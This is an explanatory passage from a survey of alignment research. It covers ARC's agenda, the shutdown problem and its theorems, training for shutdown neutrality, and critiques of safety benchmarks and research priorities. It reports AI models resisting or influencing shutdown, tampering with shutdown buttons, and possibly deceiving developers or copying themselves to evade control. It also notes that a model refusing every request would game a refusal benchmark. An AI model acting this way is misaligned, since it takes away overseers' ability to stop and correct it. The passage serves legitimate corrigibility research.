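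Christiano and colleagues deliberately put off defining "knowledge". Each counterexample had to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows this, for instance because it correctly predicts the effects of the theft it denies. Every strategy so far had failed in such clear cases, so the borderline ones could wait. That was sensible while every strategy failed, but without a definition it would be hard for anyone to certify that one had succeeded.

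ARC's later problems are precise enough for a machine to refute, but they are further from the original question about the diamond. The no-coincidence conjecture, if true, would show that short advice exists, but not that anyone can find it efficiently. *Returning to ARC* rates the existence of explanations as very likely and the chance of finding them efficiently as "less than 50-50". It gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete, and says failure could well become apparent within 6 to 12 months.

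ARC now hopes to estimate how often a network would cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This requires a mathematical function that scores outcomes, which *A Mike's-Eye View* describes as the most neglected part of the agenda. In the 2021 version of the problem, an overseer could postpone deciding how to score outcomes by asking where the diamond was. Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to make such questions answerable. According to the same account, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

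## The shutdown problem: from a wish to axioms and experiments

If people found out that the AI guarding the vault had let the diamond go, they would want to switch it off. A capable system might stop them, because almost any task goes better if the system keeps running. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong suggested instead making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

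The wish is for a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it. An agent that wanted to be switched off might do harm to make someone do it.

### Five conditions on a utility function

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its developers' attempts to correct it. They studied shutdown as a small, crude case of correction. Their agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and they wanted a function that met five conditions:

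1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious way to make an agent accept shutdown is to score its work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and give it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. This works only while the reward is close to the value of the work. Suppose the work is worth 10 points, the chance of a press is 50%, and disabling the button takes 1 point off the score. With a shutdown reward of 0, the agent expects 5 points if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. With a reward of 20, the agent presses the button itself. A reward of 10 avoids both problems until the value of the work changes.

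Utility indifference adjusts the reward automatically. For each action a, it adds this compensation to the shutdown reward:

f(a) = (expected value of the work if nobody presses, given a) − (expected shutdown reward if somebody presses, given a)

Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent now expects a total of 10 for leaving it alone and 9 for disabling it, so it leaves the button alone.

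The compensation satisfies the first condition and, on one reading, the last, but it fails the other three. Suppose the agent writes software for cranes on a building site, and making the cranes obey the shutdown button would lower its utility by 0.1. If the designers subtract 1,000 when the agent shuts down while the cranes keep moving, the compensation rises by 1,000 and cancels the penalty. The agent still gets 10 from cranes that ignore the button and 9.9 from cranes that obey it, so it writes software that ignores the button.

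Soares and colleagues used a coin toss to show how the second and third conditions fail. The agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the work would be worth 10 when the button isn't pressed, and the compensation when it is pressed would also be 10. The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown to avoid bad news. For the same reason, it would remove a device that pressed the button on heads.

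Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the coin problem. The crane problem seemed harder because the compensation itself causes it. They had no solution that met all five conditions, and suggested that meeting them might require giving up utility maximisation altogether.

### Thornley's premises

Instead of assuming that the agent has a utility function of this kind, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks which weaker conditions on the agent's preferences are enough to cause trouble. These preferences are over lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with the probability the agent assigns to each.

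| Premise | What it demands | Thornley's view of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | A preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available | Utility indifference drops it, with the faults above |
| Transitivity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z | Hard to see how this would help |
| Backward induction | It predicts its next choice and takes that into account now | It could not think even one step ahead |
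| Better chances | It prefers a higher chance of what it prefers | It could not act sensibly under uncertainty |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between outcomes it is indifferent between makes no difference | Hard to see how this would help |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | It cares about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button | Natural to try, but hard to verify |
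| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent | Worth exploring |
| Patience | It will sometimes accept less now for more later | It would be less useful |

The first six premises together imply that an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers to be off. This is unsurprising, because in this theorem the agent loses nothing by tampering and becomes more likely to get what it prefers.

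An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. Completeness, option set independence and transitivity make that rare. Suppose an agent discovers facts, and prefers more facts to fewer when comparing two short runs or two long ones. Each run yields between 0 and 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. Each short run can therefore match at most one long run, so the agent is indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs and has a preference in at least 30.

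Making an agent give up something it values in order to tamper doesn't reliably prevent tampering either. Thornley's remaining theorem adds the assumption that the agent is patient, and the technical assumption that runs with the same achievements at each step and the same shutdown time are equally good. A patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If an extra step without discoveries is worth nothing to it, it will also give up those 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding the 101. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

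To be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone, developers must be sure that it violates at least one premise, so the list of premises is also a list of places to look for a solution. As in data privacy, an impossibility result showed researchers what they might weaken, in this case an assumption about the agent. In 2024, Thornley found no premise for which it was clear both that developers could train a useful agent to violate it and that violating it would keep the agent shutdownable.

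### Giving up completeness

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops completeness. He wants the agent to have preferences only between trajectories (whole runs, up to shutdown) of the same length, a condition he calls POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer a long run with 5 facts to a long run with 4, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs, however many facts either run had.

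Preferences here are defined by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Incomplete preferences are common in this sense. For example, someone may choose at random between pistachio and plain mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always choose mint chocolate chip over plain mint.

An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world can never be certain how long its run will be. Its actions only change the odds, as in his example of a misaligned agent that cares about nothing but paperclips:

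| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between the columns. Thornley also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer who doesn't mind which of two coffees she gets won't pay extra to influence the choice. Resisting leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip in both columns, so it always allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. It holds even though the agent's goal is useless to everyone else, which is why he proposes POST as a backstop in case alignment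 fails.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also connects shutdown with incomplete preferences. In that 2025 paper, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, and the person sends it a message that includes an instruction about shutting down.

### Rewarding an agent for varying its run

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used gridworlds like those built to test for reward hacking to train an agent to satisfy POST. In a typical gridworld, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learns to step on the button every time.

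The new method puts the agent in the same gridworld many times in a row and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run both earn a reward of 1 before the adjustment for repeated lengths. In that adjustment, a is the number of earlier attempts of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first attempt's length on the second attempt multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. An agent with no memory can't alternate on purpose, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

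Two measures track this:

- **Usefulness** is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.
- **Neutrality** is the entropy of its choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0.

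An agent that always presses the button and takes the larger coin therefore has perfect usefulness and no neutrality.

### Results in gridworlds and language models

The first agents were very simple and trained in a single gridworld. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 with new layouts.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
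|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The gain in usefulness was unexpected. Agents with ordinary rewards did better on the training gridworlds but worse on new ones, perhaps because choosing at random keeps an agent from memorising the training gridworlds. The neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that chose one length 79% of the time would still score about 0.74.

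Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the gridworlds. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times. They then gave it the option of influencing a human overseer so that it could run for longer. A model trained with ordinary rewards did so 91% of the time, and the new method reduced this to 47%. But a model that had only learned to answer at random would also do so about 50% of the time, and the theory predicts 0%.

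A newer account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, has a better test. The test used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 500 questions in which the model could make a longer run more likely. As in the paperclip example, doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length of run.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
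|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% | 53% | 0% |

Random answering can't explain these results, because it would have pushed both averages towards 50%. The models had trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes, so the effect also carried over to a new kind of question. But an agent that pays 30% of the time still falls far short of one that never pays.

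Control questions suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing its shutdown improved its score for every length, Qwen still chose to do so, while Llama became reluctant. Qwen was also close to indifferent when influencing shutdown didn't affect its score. Llama may have learned to avoid answers that influence shutdown, which is safe here but isn't the property the theory describes.

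### Would the property last?

Defining preference by behaviour avoids the question of what a language model really wants, but the evidence is then only as good as the range of choices tested, and multiple-choice questions about scores cover a narrow range. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any trajectory into a shutdown test, which could provide more realistic cases.

Training a model to satisfy POST reliably might also be as hard as aligning it. Thornley expects it to be easier, because a program can observe the length of a run and reward the model accurately, whereas deciding whether an agent has manipulated someone takes judgement. Cullen and colleagues list this as a hypothesis they have yet to test.

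The experiments also don't show whether the property survives further training. The researchers tested the models after the new training, without first giving them another round of ordinary training. The gridworld agents trained with ordinary rewards all had a neutrality of zero, so a developer who later rewards a model for finishing long tasks may well undo the effect. Mixing the two kinds of training might prevent this, and testing that on a small model would take little compute.

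An agent might also abandon incomplete preferences on its own. Someone who swaps mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, ends up with something worse than she started with. A clever agent might notice that it is open to such trades and complete its preferences to prevent them. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but engineers only need an agent that can follow such a plan.

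### What neutrality permits and what it costs

Neutrality rules out resistance only when resisting has a drawback and no offsetting benefit. An agent that copies itself to a faster computer may do better work however long it runs, and also become harder to switch off. The theory allows this, and Qwen's answers to the control questions were consistent with it.

Creating other agents raises the same difficulty. Asked about *Towards shutdownable agents*, one of the researchers conceded that POST doesn't guarantee an agent won't do this. He argued that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable copy without neutrality would probably require a separate training process. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to avoid shutdown by hiding its actions, so people would probably notice. This is reassuring only if hiding would require the agent to give something up and people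 are watching.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In his example, an agent can extend a two-step run to five steps and collect many more coins. A neutral agent does so only half the time, however many coins are at stake. He compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who decides he would be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because he prefers freedom to jail, whereas the neutral agent has no preference between long and short runs.

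That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the user may still care about the missing coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in practice, where an agent can't fix how long it runs and would work as though it had no influence over that length. Even so, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the agent won't spend a minute recharging just to keep running. Designers would have to define shutdown narrowly enough to exclude such cases.

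### Is the theorem about the right agent?

Thorstad also questions whether the theorem supports the fear of catastrophe. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that wants to keep running may change its mind when people ask it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. An agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had tampered with the button after such a request, so it would violate one of Thornley's premises.

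Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but worried that an agent punished for blocking the button might learn not to block it and still mislead people or build a decoy button. Nobody could tell from its behaviour in training whether it would. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent otherwise cares so little about people that it would ignore an emphatic warning. They therefore disagree about how well ordinary training teaches concern for people's wishes, a question the theorem can't settle.

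Experiments with models from 2025 are ambiguous on this point. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models were solving a list of mathematics problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Results depended heavily on the wording and position of the instruction. According to Thorstad, one version of the instruction reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3 but only to 72% in Grok 4, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance may have been confusion about which instruction mattered more, which is less alarming than a wish to survive but can still prevent shutdown.

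### The five questions, and the rest of corrigibility

The concepts in the shutdown problem are well defined, except for shutdown itself. Soares and colleagues asked whether an agent running a building site should stop all its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or stay partly active to make the site safe. Others can check the theorems and repeat the measurements, though an agent can score high on neutrality and usefulness without being shutdownable. The assumptions are unusually clear because each theorem states its own. Experiments on small models provide safe, inexpensive feedback. An explicit chain of premises connects this work to the original worry, and the weakest premises are that resisting shutdown always leaves the agent worse off overall and that the training lasts.

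Soares and colleagues called shutdown a "small subset" of corrigibility. Their broader notion has four parts, and a neutral agent satisfies them only partially:

- **Accepting shutdown and changes.** Neutrality deals with shutdown. It does not make the agent accept changes to its goals while it keeps running.
- **Not deceiving or manipulating its developers.** It removes one motive, the wish to influence when shutdown happens. An agent could still lie to get more paperclips.
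- **Repairing broken safety measures.** Neutrality works against this. Fixing the shutdown button costs effort and makes an early shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent won't do it unless it has some other reason to.
- **Preserving people's control as it builds other agents or modifies itself.** It offers no guarantee.

*Human Control* (2023) argues that shutdown is still worth concentrating on because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Developers could then repair the shutdown button and change the system's goals. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and a neutral agent may have reasons to hide the problem.

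## When a precise problem misses the worry

The shutdown problem has exact definitions and theorems, but a neutral agent could still lie to people or build other agents that refuse to stop. Critics of alignment research expect such gaps. Some argue that nobody can define alignment, and others argue that researchers measure the wrong things or settle on a question too early.

### Whether anyone can define alignment

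Großmann (2026) makes the most sweeping case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can guarantee it in general even where someone does define it, and that even a guarantee would not keep society safe.

He supports the first claim with three premises. One is that a bad outcome doesn't prove misalignment. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, as its developers wished. If transformers later caused great harm, anyone who judged by outcomes alone would have to call the system misaligned in retrospect. Developers therefore have to fix a target in advance. But they can't derive a single target from human values, because people disagree, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and their values change, partly through using AI. Even choosing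 a modest target requires judgement. For example, researchers who removed gender stereotypes from a program's word associations cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

The second claim has five premises:

- **Verification.** No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, and checking even simple properties of common neural networks can take impractically long.
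- **Monitoring.** For some models, no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
- **Training.** Developers train on proxies, and a model may behave well only during training.
- **Overlapping knowledge.** A model that may not attack software could notice a flaw in a common encryption library and avoid the faulty function. Its odd workaround would show others where the flaw is.
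- **Scale.** Rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million answers fails 1,000 times a day if it gives a billion answers.

The third claim concerns deployed AI systems, which change the world they act in. For example, if a program sends more police to a district, they record more crime there, and the program then sends even more police. A little permissible help from an AI system may be all a weak hacking group needs to succeed. Agents that each behave well can also behave badly as a group. Even if developers align the group, the same problem arises when it deals with people and institutions.

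Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions. Most of what alignment researchers have made precise falls under this concession. They can count false reports of success or measure a grader gap without a theory of human values. Similarly, people disagree about privacy, but Dwork defined a part of it that statisticians could use.

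The results on verification apply only to procedures that must work for every program. No procedure can determine whether any given program will stop, but a programmer can easily write a loop that runs ten times and then stops. Großmann accepts that restricted cases may be easier but replies that anyone who wants a general guarantee has to consider the worst case. That is true, but few alignment researchers promise such a guarantee. The main exception is ARC, which wanted a method that would work for any predictor.

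The third claim still holds after the concession because it concerns the link between narrow results and the original worry. Dwork could add up the privacy losses of separate procedures, but alignment has no comparable rule for combining results, so ten separate successes don't make a system safe. However, Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites on groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This weakens the evidence, since the groups may have behaved badly because their members did.

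An earlier essay, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, compares alignment to marriage and raising children, which people keep working at and never solve. A commenter replied that a system able to keep managing the problem would count as a solution. This is a fair answer to the charge of a category mistake, but someone would still have to find out whether the system could keep managing the problem for years.

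### What a safety score measures

A narrow problem can also go wrong if its measure has low construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. For example, if a benchmark scores safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, would get full marks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* to see how common such weaknesses are. They coded the benchmarks by hand and call the counts indicative.

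| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses fixed data, chosen in advance | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only for known kinds of risk | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly on pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer | 143 | 68% |
| Takes its definitions or measures from an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of harm | 36 | 17% |

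Fixed data at least lets two laboratories compare their results. Testing only isolated exchanges is a more serious weakness for alignment, because a test with one question and one answer can't reveal whether an agent that works for 12 hours will drop a safeguard in the eleventh. Scores are also hard to interpret because few tests use established definitions. If a developer halves a model's toxicity score, nobody knows whether users suffer half as much harm.

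Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark designers. To improve coverage, designers should state which risks they leave out, search for failures nobody has foreseen, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. They should weigh failures by how common and severe they are, and report uncertainty. They should also say whose values define harm, record the exact version of everything they use, draw test cases from real use, and revise the benchmark with the people affected.

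To account for how common a problem is, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real conversations | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
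| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column follows from the formula. The paper prints different figures for violence and sexual content, apparently because someone mixed up the two rows. The model refuses requests about violence least often, but users get more unrefused answers about sexual content. Frequency alone is also a bad guide, because a single bad answer about self-harm may lead to a death. The calculation also assumes the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts.

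Yu and colleagues then built their own benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as great, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health official would find this estimate more useful than the failure rate alone. However, each step towards measuring real-world harm adds an assumption that someone has to check. The estimate depends on a guess about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and the AI model that graded the responses agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 samples.

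Because a measure can have poor validity, researchers have reason to test it before optimising for it. Højmark and colleagues did this by trying their measure of reward-seeking on models with known aims. Measuring is still worthwhile, because without a measure nobody would have found that one of Anthropic's weak-to-strong methods, which did well on small models, made no clear difference to a large one.

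### Looking where measurement is easy

Researchers might measure well and still measure the wrong things. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an online essay, compares most alignment researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight. It says they work on easy problems instead of the ones humanity's survival may depend on. The essay assumes this and doesn't try to prove it.

The largest relevant count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identified 2,182 as safety research. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, and about 1% studied people. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, although the field's public arguments for its work are mostly about catastrophe.

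Silva's main subject is racial harm. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, but none named Black communities. All 77 papers that did were classed as ethics research, and they drew on participants, deployed systems and audits far more often than the safety papers did. A field that accepts mostly automated scores as evidence will tend to miss harms that appear only when someone studies people.

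The definitions partly explain these results. Silva generally classed research on social bias as ethics. Silva also gave each paper only one main topic, so the 113 papers on scalable oversight are not among the 28, even though many people study oversight because they fear catastrophe. The count also leaves out the many alignment papers that appear only on company websites and forums.

*Brainrot* (2026) found a similar gap. Of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, ten dealt with harm to people's thinking or mental health, such as addiction or loss of skill. Loss of skill is one way gradual disempowerment could reinforce itself, so this neglect may matter.

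Other counts fit less well with the streetlight explanation, that researchers favor problems that are easy to measure. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 core problems and how many research agendas address each. The numbers range from 29, for goals that fail to carry over to new situations, to zero, for plans too complex for people to check. But 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, which is about as hard to measure as anything in the field.

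A ranking of research areas can favor measurable work through the way it defines tractability. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability, then ranked the areas by the product of the two averages. They defined an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluation, detection or monitoring.

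| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |

The specialists rated the two areas about equally important, but evaluation is expected to produce measurable results sooner, so a funder who followed the ranking would choose it. That is a sensible way to spend $10 million, but if every funder did it, nobody would fund work on the slower problem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition puts long-term work at a disadvantage. The exact ranking means little, since some of the leading areas had only three or four ratings.

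There is less evidence about where the money goes. O'Brien and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for testing AI agents on realistic tasks and planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of research. We can't tell from either figure what it turned down. The UK's Alignment Project pays for complexity theory, where results may take years. A comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* suggests that such funding might be rare because a funder can hardly tell who deserves the money if good work looks obscure for years.

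In 2024, researchers who answered AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* generally thought that research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well. But they disagree about which way the field leans. In a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, one participant agreed that jobs at AI companies push people towards currently important problems, but thought the online alignment community was too credulous about ambitious new directions.

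So researchers do cluster where automated scores are available, but the evidence doesn't establish that they choose problems for that reason, or that the neglected problems matter more. If the neglected problems do matter more, one remedy is to make more of them precise. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues for something similar, giving priority to making illegible problems legible. Legible problems are those that company leaders and officials can readily recognise. These leaders and officials would hold back a dangerous system until such a problem was solved, so solving it may simply bring the release forward. Illegible problems are hard to solve, and developers may ignore the solution.

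### Settling on a question too early

Making a problem precise means choosing definitions, and those definitions may be wrong. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, raised this concern about calls to give alignment a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. He summed up the field's aim as "make AIs well-behaved" and divided research into three kinds: defining "AIs" and "well-behaved", working out what the definitions imply, and solving the resulting problem. He argued that every proposed solution assumes some definitions and that researchers should state them. Several sets of definitions can then coexist.

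Shimi saw two ways researchers could choose a single paradigm too soon. They could put all their effort into understanding one basic concept, such as agency. But a field's first paradigm often can't handle the questions that later turn out to be fundamental, and replacing it takes decades, which may be too long given the pace of AI progress. They could also fix the definitions now and make quick progress on a problem that doesn't matter.

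Some commenters doubted that anyone held the view Shimi was arguing against. One had heard many people complain that the field lacked a paradigm, but knew of nobody who wanted to adopt one soon. Shimi said he had met the view only in private conversations. Another commenter called his proposal a modest attempt at a paradigm and asked what anyone should do differently, since researchers were already fairly good at not committing to one approach. Shimi answered that separating each large proposal into its definitions would show where they really disagreed.

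Work on the shutdown problem supports his view. Thornley kept much the same idea of good behaviour as Soares and colleagues but changed their assumption about the agent, which led to a testable method.

Having no shared problems is also a danger. The early electricity researchers Kuhn describes had none, and their results did not build on one another. Later researchers could extend the work of Burns and colleagues because they kept the same procedure and score, but this meant their work was also only weakly connected to human supervision.

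Bad formulations may last longer in alignment than in other fields. Physicists stopped using classical mechanics to describe very small objects when experiments contradicted it, but rival approaches to alignment differ mainly in what they predict about systems that nobody has built. Researchers therefore have to look for bad assumptions deliberately, as ARC did by having a breaker attack each proposal. ARC still spent about a person-year on a conjecture that an AI model then refuted. One group can recover from that, but much more work would have been lost if the whole field had made the conjecture its central problem.

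### Showing that something will not happen

Alignment researchers mostly measure rates and averages, while the most serious worries concern events that must not happen even once. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls this an evidence-of-absence problem. A researcher can show that a system is able to do something with a good demonstration, but showing that it will never do it means considering every condition it might meet, including attacks by users and tests in which it hides its behaviour.

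Passing every test only puts an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can rule out failure rates of 0.3% or more with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. These bounds apply to real use only if the tests resemble it and the system behaves the same way in both.

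Aircraft designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't propose such a number for AI, because nobody has the data to calculate one. He takes from aviation the principle that the worse the possible harm, the stronger the evidence should be, and proposes that researchers should:

1. Register their plans and release code, data and models before publication, with documented exceptions for dangerous material.
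2. Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Match the strength of each claim to the evidence.
4. Have at least one independent team try to refute any major safety claim.
5. Keep data and models available in stable, labelled versions.
6. Publish attacks on a result alongside it.
7. Maintain a list of uncertainties, with numbers where possible.
8. Separate speculation from fact.

In his scoring guide, the last principle becomes whether a paper makes clear how far decision makers should rely on it. The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory papers need only label their conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, while claims used to justify deployment must normally meet all eight.

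In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst cases or attacks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. He scored the papers alone. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

The proposed documentation and outside checks would take time and money, so a laboratory that adopted the rules alone would fall behind its competitors. The rules would burden small groups most. Navaie also concedes that registering plans could slow exploratory work and that a rich laboratory could produce convincing paperwork for research with little rigor. He suggests that conferences make the practices a condition of publication and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute important results. A lottery would select some claims for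 independent checking, and outside teams would get free computing time. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the rules are more reliable.

Even full compliance with the rules would not supply the missing evidence. The rules make a safety claim easier to check, but Navaie says they can't certify any system as safe. A developer who can't show that failures never happen can sometimes choose a setting where a few failures do little harm. Buhl and colleagues did this in their safety case sketch, which required only a low error rate.
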